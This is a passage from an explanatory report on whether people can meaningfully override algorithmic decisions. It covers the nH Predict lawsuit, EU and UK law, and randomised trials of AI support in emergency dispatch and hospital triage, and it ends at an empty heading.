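| The same, but 19 in 20 wrong acceptances go unnoticed | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Never |
| An inquiry blames whoever followed the software | 10 | 40 | 1 | 22% |

With these figures, the written reason matters much less than the difference in scrutiny. A service that examines every override but only a few acceptances can put its dispatchers in the third or fourth row even if it penalises the two mistakes equally. Most dispatchers also care what happens to the patients, which would move their thresholds back towards 50 per cent. But a dispatcher in the third row who is 80 per cent sure that the woman should go first has to act against their own interest to send her the ambulance.

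Auditors need written reasons to tell a good override from a hunch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting one, which would remove part of the imbalance between the two. It also says that organisations shouldn't punish reviewers for mistakes, though reviewers may still face consequences for incorrect decisions. Reviewers may find that distinction hard to rely on, and the regulator admits that monitoring them can make them less willing to question an algorithm.

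Performance targets can discourage overrides even when they measure something else. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare claimants had reported, and issued debt notices where the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because managers measured how many notices they issued. Better incentives would not have fixed the scheme, though, because it calculated debts by spreading annual income evenly over fortnights. The government later conceded that this was not a lawful basis for a debt, and clerks checking one notice at a time couldn't have changed the method.

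Staff may also serve their employer's interests when they have no target to meet. EDPS describes an experiment in which the European Commission's research centre gave AI recommendations to 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They showed no preference for fair recommendations over unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. The experiment concerned discrimination, so it doesn't show what a nurse would do about a medical error, but it suggests that permission to override isn't enough if reviewers think their employer would prefer them to accept the recommendation.

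### Blame for systems that operators barely control

The last row of the table describes the opposite danger, in which reviewers take the blame for following the system. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

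Elish's main examples are the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Elish argues that automation had given pilots little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at the hardest moment. In a passage that EDPS quotes, she adds that people do badly in roles where they "must jump into an emergency situation at the last minute".

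The operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but Elish claims that public accounts gave those mistakes too much weight compared with the design, training and management that made them likely. Two famous accidents can't show how often this happens, but the case of the Uber test driver, who bore the liability after 0.2 seconds' warning, fits the pattern.

Fear of this kind of blame helps only if the reviewer can recognise the error. A nurse who has only a wrong medication list can't avoid the blame by being more careful. The fear might also make reviewers override more readily, and the 22 per cent threshold in the last row would produce many false overrides. In the same job, a reviewer may risk both having to explain a correction, which worried the Polish clerks, and suffering for failing to make one, as Elish's operators did.

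### The nH Predict lawsuit

Pressure to agree with software is also at issue in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the parent of the largest US health insurer, though the court has not yet decided whether that pressure existed. The case concerns care after a hospital stay, for example in a nursing home, under Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover older Americans.

nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the person should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in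 2022. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target allegedly risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, an employee would have about five hours' leeway on a 20-day estimate. If it applied to the average over a caseload, an employee with 50 such patients would have ten days' leeway in total, and one patient who needed ten extra days would use it all.

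UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, says that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that they follow Medicare's criteria. Its care support team uses the tool to suggest care and help families plan, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). This account could be true even if the alleged target exists, because a medical director could sign every denial while the coordinators who deal with patients work to a target that influences which cases they send to the director and what they recommend.

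On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is therefore whether the company did what it had promised. The ruling did not decide whether an insurer may use such a tool.

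The "90 per cent error rate" cited in accounts of the case is also an allegation. The plaintiffs say that appeals overturn more than 90 per cent of the company's claim denials, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). But their complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals reverse about 18 of every 10,000 denials, and the 9,980 that patients did not appeal remain untested.

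The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that gets far enough to allow a court challenge. If that is true, some reversals reflect legal tactics and are weaker evidence that the original denials were wrong. High reversal rates are also not unique to this tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found that 97 per cent of appealed denials processed by naviHealth were reversed, compared with about 95 per cent of appealed nursing-home denials in general.

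The evidence most relevant to the veto may come from personnel files. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents, going back to November 2017, about the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who make recommendations on this care. UnitedHealth had produced such documents only for medical directors. The court added coordinators but denied the plaintiffs' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code.

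UnitedHealth says the claim that the tool makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise", and the court left that dispute for later. The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the timing alone doesn't show that the tool caused the rise.

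In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about evidence and a new defence concerning premiums (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. As of late 2026, the target and the threat of discipline are still allegations.

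### Who makes the final decision in WISeR

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started a programme in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, against Medicare's coverage rules. Under the terms CMS announced, only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails those rules.

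Requiring a human only for refusals makes sense here because approving one patient's nerve stimulator, unlike sending an ambulance, doesn't take it from another.

Naming a final decision-maker doesn't guarantee that person's independence. In WISeR, the technology company supplies the clinician who makes the final decision, and CMS pays the company a share of the spending that its reviews avert. CMS also adjusts the payment for quality, which may discourage wrongful refusals. But the clinician's freedom to disagree with the software still depends on how the company treats clinicians who approve more requests than it expected.

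### What European and UK law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises. An organisation can't escape the rule by adding someone who approves everything. The official guidelines, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than "a token gesture".

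The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to a letter in the Dutch Senate's papers (Eerste Kamer, 2025), this applies even if a person makes the final decision.

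By the same reasoning, an ambulance service's priority score might count as the decision if dispatchers rely on it heavily enough. But, as with the Durham police, how often they follow the score isn't enough to show whether they do.

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to define real human involvement. Its advice to the government (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to select people for closer checks without a specific law, as long as they have first dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each case. The regulator published draft guidance on human involvement in March 2025 and, after a consultation, a final version in July 2025.

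The draft covers all four conditions for a usable veto. Reviewers need enough time, though the regulator sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. They must be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks and to contact the person concerned if necessary. They should know how the algorithm reaches its results and where it tends to fail. They must be allowed to overrule it, and must do so when necessary. The draft describes a manager who can see that a performance alert names the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system, so the alert stands despite the manager's formal authority.

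The final version of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's guidance likewise calls for manageable workloads, real authority and monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The document explains how to comply with the GDPR and is not a new law. The draft describes itself as a tool, not a checklist, so an organisation could answer every question in it and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

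Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before. For most of them, it replaces the general restriction with safeguards, such as the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so automated medical triage remains subject to the stricter rules.

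Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case, and to stop the system safely.

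Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An ambulance service that forbade its dispatchers to use a working override button would probably breach Article 26, even if the software's supplier had complied with Article 14.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or review time. Article 14 requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act may not cover a dispatch program that adds up point values chosen by people. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so human judgement over targeting is left to other law and military policy.

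The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including dispatch and triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Dispatchers in the EU can't rely on Article 26 until December 2027, although the GDPR already applies.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

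Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 such policies and found that they depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The policies then make a faulty system look acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend the software alone can say that a human makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that human.

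Green and Ben Wagner repeated the warning at an event in September 2024, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, saying that people may blame reviewers for harm caused by poor design or by the choice to use the algorithm at all. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm before using it and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. For an ambulance service, this would mean testing whether dispatchers catch the software's errors before citing their veto as a safeguard.

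The EDPS paper identifies similar problems in its list of 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology, which is assumed to operate only in the conditions its designers expected and to hand unusual cases to a person. A system may not detect that a case is unusual, or may have no way to pass it on. In the ambulance case, the software has no information about slurred speech, so nothing triggers a request for the dispatcher's help.

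Organisations make ten mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Seven concern how people and systems interact. Organisations assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it, and that reviewers have the authority to decide and the tools to override. They also assume that people and machines work better together than either does alone, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a bad system. The other three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a score for the risk of serious violence by a partner, and sometimes followed it uncritically.

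The EDPS quotes a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on operators' ability to oversee automatic systems. She pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The problem is less serious for a dispatcher who heard the call and so has evidence the software lacks.

Many of the paper's examples are cases where oversight had already failed, so they show that each assumption can be wrong but not how often it is. EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as fully automated if staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and that they give reviewers time, decent working conditions and freedom from reprisals for overriding the system.

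The best reply to Green is that a legal duty gives reviewers legal grounds to refuse. Without one, a dispatcher who objects to an order to always follow the ranking is disobeying a supervisor. Once Article 26 applies, the dispatcher can answer that the service must give them authority to override. The AI Act also extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. The nH Predict case lends the reply some support from outside Europe. The lawsuit survived because UnitedHealth had stated that physicians and clinical staff would decide, and that statement also led the court to order the company to disclose how it evaluates and disciplines its staff.

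Green could respond that such a promise helps only after the harm. Lokken's family got no help from it while they were paying for his care, and an insurer could avoid the next lawsuit by removing the promise from its documents. A statutory duty is harder to remove, but a regulator may take months to enforce it, and a dispatcher has to choose between two patients within minutes. The duty helps then only if the dispatcher already expects the service to back a reasonable override that turns out badly.

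## Emergency dispatch: two randomised trials

Even a dispatcher who can count on the service's backing needs to know when an override is likely to help. The best evidence comes from two randomised trials on live emergency calls, one in Denmark and one in Sweden. For *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found no other randomised trials.

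### The dispatcher's task

Emergency dispatch involves deciding how urgently a patient needs help and which patient gets the next free ambulance. In Copenhagen, nurses and paramedics answer the medical calls. If they suspect a cardiac arrest, they send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor, and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. *To explain or not to explain?* notes that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions, and that cardiac arrests make up less than 1 per cent of Copenhagen's emergency calls. Dispatchers therefore have to recognise a rare event from a bystander's description.

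In the two Swedish regions, two or three nurses at each centre answer calls and work through a questionnaire that suggests a priority for each patient. A separate ambulance dispatcher assigns the vehicles. The person who can overrule a ranking may therefore not have heard the calls, and would then have to ask the nurses who did.

Dispatchers were used to advice from software before either trial. Seattle's ordinary dispatch program, for example, recommends which types of unit to send based on the reported problem and the location (Garcia and Jones, 2022, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). The trials tested advice on harder questions, namely what was wrong with the patient (Denmark) and which of several patients was sickest (Sweden).

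### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The trial in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Software analysed 169,049 calls. Every second, it estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from what the caller and dispatcher had said so far. When the estimate crossed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the alert to be shown to the dispatcher or hidden. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who heeded one were to send the ambulance and the doctor at once. Hildt notes that the software gave no reasons for its predictions.

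Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1 per cent) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of alerts runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better. The alerts didn't make dispatchers noticeably faster either. When dispatchers saw an alert, they recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden.

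The trial had little room to show a benefit. It counted only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of these without help, compared with 77.5 per cent of all arrests. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a 10-point difference, but recognition would have risen by only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert.

Dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the software and that more training might have helped. Some later accounts are more favourable to the software. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, write that the trial "further validated" real-time support, and report the figures of 93.1 and 90.5 per cent without mentioning that the difference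 was not significant.

### The cost of heeding every alert

Over all the calls it processed, the software found more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms:

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly passed over | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

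Nearly all calls are about something else, so even the small gap in the second row amounts to many calls. Wrongly flagging 2.6 per cent of about 168,000 such calls produces more than 4,300 false alerts, compared with about 940 correct ones.

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have found 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. They give the 54 alongside figures for all 169,049 calls, but it equals the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with alerts plus the 32 they missed without them. Over all 1,110 arrests, the gap in the table's first row would be at least 83. Both the 54 and the 1,519 therefore seem to come from the randomised calls, so the ratio is fair.

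The extra responses would have averaged about three a day and raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent. If one in ten of the newly recognised patients survived as a result, saving each life would take about 280 extra responses. That may be worthwhile on a quiet morning, but on a busy night each response could take a crew and a doctor away from somebody else who is gravely ill. Dispatchers who ignored a correct alert may have been showing algorithm aversion, but they were also using a system whose alerts were wrong more than four times in five.

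The main comparison can't show whether dispatchers judged the alerts well, because the researchers first excluded the false alerts, which made up 4,283 of the 5,242 randomised calls. The remaining calls show how often dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest when the alert was right, but not how often they resisted a wrong one. False alerts may have led some dispatchers to send a full response that the patient didn't need. Testing this would require comparing the 2,122 calls where dispatchers saw a false alert with the 2,161 where it was hidden. Blomberg and colleagues report only that 2,764 of these 4,283 calls received a full response, whether because of an alert or because the patient seemed gravely ill anyway.

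The trial also can't show whether relying on alerts led dispatchers to overlook any of the 15 per cent of arrests that the software missed. A later analysis of the software's errors, which Lee and colleagues summarise, linked missed arrests to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. Dispatchers may struggle with the same calls, but they can ask the caller to check the patient's breathing again.

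### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish trial, known as MADLAD, tested a choice like the one between the man with chest pain and the woman who had fallen, but with less urgent patients. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues ran it in Uppsala and Västmanland between February 2021 and December 2024, and reported it in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (2026). It covered adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

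When an ambulance came free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on the screen and pressed a button. In about half of cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to whichever patient they thought needed it most.

The score used 2,367 pieces of information, including answers to the questionnaire and common words and word pairs in the nurses' notes. A note about slurred speech could therefore affect the score if those words had appeared often enough in earlier notes.

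Spangler and colleagues judged the decisions using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, breathing and temperature. Ambulance crews measured these when they arrived. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, and ties also counted as correct. After exclusions, the trial had 1,245 situations, and the algorithm's score was displayed in 660 of them.

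| Who chose the patient | Sickest patient first |
|---|---|
| Random choice (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the score | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the score | 68.3% |
| Software always followed (estimate) | 72.2% |

The score thus led to one more correct choice in about every 17 situations. Dispatchers who saw it also decided faster, sending the ambulance a median of 96 seconds after pressing the button, compared with 202 seconds for those who didn't. Spangler and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, and the time saved is small next to a typical wait of about half an hour.

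The main result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues had aimed for 1,500 situations but stopped early to include the study in a doctoral thesis. They had to estimate missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and warn that a different random seed can make the result non-significant. Lee and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias and the Danish trial as raising "some concerns".

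The researchers dropped 350 comparisons because the dispatcher had compared the same patients again before sending an ambulance. Control cases were overrepresented here too, with 200 of the 350 starting in the group without the score. Some dispatchers may have pressed the button again hoping to see the score, which would be the opposite of algorithm aversion.

### What the Swedish overrides cost

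Without seeing the score, dispatchers chose the patient it ranked highest 54.0 per cent of the time. With the score on display, this rose to 80.9 per cent, so they overrode the software in the other 19.1 per cent of situations. Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2 per cent of decisions would have been correct if dispatchers had never overridden it. The actual figure was 68.3 per cent, so the cost of each override was

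(72.2 − 68.3) / 0.191 ≈ 20 percentage points

When dispatchers overrode the software, their choice was correct about 20 percentage points less often than the software's would have been. They overrode about 126 of 660 recommendations and made about 26 fewer correct decisions as a result. They can have corrected at most about 50 errors, and only if the other 76 or so overrides all created one. They did not meet the break-even condition, because they caught too few errors for the number of correct recommendations they rejected.

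The screen also showed the software's confidence in each recommendation, with red for high and orange for low. The colour had no detectable effect on the dispatchers, who followed 81.7 per cent of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3 per cent of low-confidence ones. It should have had an effect, because the high-confidence recommendations were right 78.5 per cent of the time and the low-confidence ones 67.4 per cent. The dispatchers saw only a colour, so they may not have known how much accuracy differed between the two.

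Nearly all of the loss came from overriding confident recommendations. If dispatchers had followed these and otherwise decided as they did, an estimated 71.8 per cent of decisions would have been correct, and the loss relative to full compliance would have been 0.4 points instead of 3.9. On average, an override lowered the chance of a correct decision by about 4 points when the software was unsure and by more than 40 when it was confident. Both figures are rough, since they rest on about 75 and 50 overrides respectively, but they suggest that a veto over the uncertain cases did patients very little harm.

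These estimates don't establish that dispatchers should always follow the score. The researchers had not planned them before the trial. There were only about 126 overrides, so chance alone gives the estimated 20-point disadvantage of overriding a margin of error of up to 17 points either way. The crew also examined the second patient later than the first. If patients tend to get worse while they wait, the one the dispatcher passed over would look sicker than at the time of the decision, which would exaggerate the disadvantage.

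NEWS is also only a proxy for need. A stroke patient who is awake, with slurred speech and normal vital signs, can score zero, so a dispatcher who rightly put her first would be marked wrong. Spangler and colleagues had weighted the parts of the software's risk score so that it would behave like NEWS, whereas the dispatchers were trying to judge who most needed an ambulance. This weakens their argument that NEWS gives neither side an unfair advantage because the software was not trained to predict it. Compared with the dispatchers, the software gave higher priority to patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, which tend to raise NEWS. The risk score did similarly well on a second measure that included hospital admission and death, but the software had been trained to predict that measure's components.

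The trial's most important limit is that it did not test overrides based on location or conditions at the scene, where a veto should add most. Before pressing the button, dispatchers had to set aside any situation in which these factors would decide the matter, for example if one patient was outdoors and at risk of hypothermia or already had a nurse at their side. This was in effect a veto, because dispatchers decided when the score should count at all. A service that made the score binding in every case would remove that veto, and could not expect to reach 72.2 per cent on the strength of this trial.

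The remaining overrides were mostly clinical judgements about who was sicker, and on those the software seems to have been more accurate. It is less clear whether dispatchers would keep following its recommendations. Spangler and colleagues found no significant change in agreement over nearly four years, but their best estimate was that the odds of agreement fell by 2 per cent a month, which would halve them in about three years.

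### How dispatch centres use AI now

Dispatch centres are adopting AI despite the lack of further trials. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* in December that 42 per cent of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating it, which includes centres that had not yet decided whether to adopt it. The 740 emergency professionals surveyed thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

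Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has done roughly that. An AI called Ava answers its non-emergency line and has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. It passes apparent emergencies to a dispatcher, and callers can ask for a person. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports that humans still answer every 911 call and that a second AI checks whether they have collected the necessary information.

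In Britain, new software for the 101 police line redirects calls meant for other agencies. According to the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, callers hear the system's interpretation of why they called and must accept or reject it. This gives the veto to the caller, who knows facts the software lacks but may be too distressed or confused to notice a mistake.

Other systems position ambulances before anyone calls. United Hatzalah, an Israeli volunteer ambulance organisation, stations vehicles where its software expects the next calls, and claims about 90 per cent accuracy (i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*). Once a call comes in, a dispatcher can choose among the nearby crews, but overruling the software can't bring a distant crew closer.

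Stroke-detection software is still experimental. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a model on recorded calls in Bergen, Norway. It combined the words of each call with hospital and prescription records that operators can't readily see. The model flagged 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed and ruled out 9 of 41 that they had wrongly suspected. But it wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of patients without a stroke. At that rate, running it on all of the about 56,000 emergency calls that the Bergen centre receives each year would raise more than 30 false alerts for every stroke it found. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more strokes. The operators did best when patients had trouble speaking, the only factor that the study linked to a prompt, top-priority response.

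Even less evidence supports the use of large language models. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about which ambulance request should come first in 76.5 per cent of written scenarios. Agreement rose to 93.8 per cent where the paramedics were unanimous, but dispatchers need advice least in those cases.

The most contested system is in Seattle. For more than two years, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to medical 911 calls and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) revealed that the fire department had not told callers or the public about the software. Live prompts began in December 2023, and the department's medical director said they had increased transfers to the nurse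 line, though the size of the increase is disputed, according to GeekWire. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) later reported that the department had not acted on a 2019 memo warning of possible bias based on accents, disabilities and race.

A wrong prompt in Seattle is more dangerous than a false alert in Copenhagen, because it can delay an ambulance that a patient needs. Neither trial tested prompts like Seattle's. Because of the risks, Spangler and colleagues excluded patients whom nurses had referred elsewhere, and they say the benefit for such patients is still unknown.

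At a council hearing in September 2026, councilmember Rob Saka said that "humans must be in the loop" (KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026)). Formally they already are, since the software prompts a dispatcher, who decides where to send the caller. But the public can't tell how often dispatchers reject a prompt, or what happens to callers when they accept one. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher at the University of Washington, said it was unclear whether the system was good or bad without more information about outcomes (UW Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle's AI use in 911 calls*). Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the power to override and that services record the software's outputs, the overrides and the final decisions. In Seattle, an audit would also have to follow up the callers whom dispatchers sent to the nurse line on the software's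 advice, to find out how many needed an ambulance.

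## Medical triage: emergency departments, scarce beds and organs

Hospitals rank patients again when they arrive, and this time the person with the veto can usually see them. How freely that person can override the ranking depends on what is scarce. A nurse in an emergency department can move a patient up the queue and move them down again ten minutes later. Many hospitals' plans for ventilator shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic gave the treating doctor no veto. In the United States, the organisations that place donated organs have overridden the ranked list so often that the federal government has intervened.

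### How software proposes an urgency level

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. A patient whose heart has stopped is a level 1, and one with signs of a stroke is usually a level 2. The nurse separates levels 3 to 5 by estimating what care the patient will need. A patient with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan is a 3, one who needs only an ankle X-ray is a 4, and one who needs a repeat prescription is a 5. *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (ACEP Now, 2023) reports that the index relies heavily on the nurse's intuition and that staff see levels 1 and 2 within minutes. Hospitals often send levels 4 and 5 to a fast track, so level 3 patients tend to wait longest.

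Nurses often choose the wrong triage level. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates between 14.5 and 33 per cent. Triage nurses in China have three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that proposes a triage level to the nurse. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the chances of death in hospital or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of admission. If the chance of intensive care, death or surgery passes a threshold, the software proposes level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the chance of admission to choose between 3, 4 and 5. The proposal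 appears within seconds with a short written explanation, and the nurse can enter a different level.

The veto lets the nurse act on information the software doesn't have. It may also help where the software was trained on poor decisions. Doctors decide whom to admit, so if they used to admit some patients too rarely, software that predicts admission can repeat that pattern, much as the cost-based algorithm repeated past spending patterns.

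### What happened in three emergency departments

Levin and colleagues studied the software in three emergency departments of one US health system, which introduced it between May 2021 and April 2023. They compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site with 180 days afterwards. The nurses' choices changed considerably:

| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
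| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 (least urgent) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

These figures give a minimum for the software's influence on the nurses. If the mix of patients stayed the same, at least 11.5 per cent of them got a different level than they would have before. The mix may have changed, since the departments recorded about 7,800 more visits. But even if all of those were minor cases, the nurses still put some 4,500 more patients in levels 4 and 5 than the earlier pattern would predict. The nurses were clearly not ignoring the advice, but these totals don't show how often they rejected it.

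The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software after adjusting for other changes. The comparison had no control group and spanned part of the pandemic, when emergency departments changed for many other reasons. Levin is also affiliated with Danaher Diagnostics. More basically, a shorter stay doesn't show that the patients whom nurses moved to level 4 belonged there. Testing that would require following those patients and counting how many later needed intensive care or came back within days.

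The hospitals had a financial reason to like the result. Faster throughput let them treat more patients, which raised their revenue by $15.4 million. Of that, $12.6 million was extra margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, as Levin and colleagues think a hospital manager would assume, but only $0.9 million was if each visit costs the same amount. A nurse who raises a patient from level 4 to level 3 takes them off the fast track and slows the department down. A manager who looked only at throughput could come to see such overrides as a nuisance, as Robodebt's managers saw careful checking.

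Other evidence on deployed triage software is more limited. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2025 review, found only six studies of clinical impact. In one of them, 8.9 per cent of patients received too low a triage level. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (2026) compared an AI-assisted method with two standard scales, with 6,000 patients per method. The AI-assisted group had shorter waits and fewer medical errors. According to the paper, an algorithm assigned patients to the three methods at random, but the paper also describes the study as observational and draws no firm conclusion about whether AI assistance caused the differences.

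Even so, nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting the same triage software in 2025. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a survey of their nurses, whose willingness to use the software was linked to how risky they thought it was and how safe they felt at work. The Chinese nurses in the interview study were unsure what they would be responsible for once software took part in triage.

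### What the nurse adds

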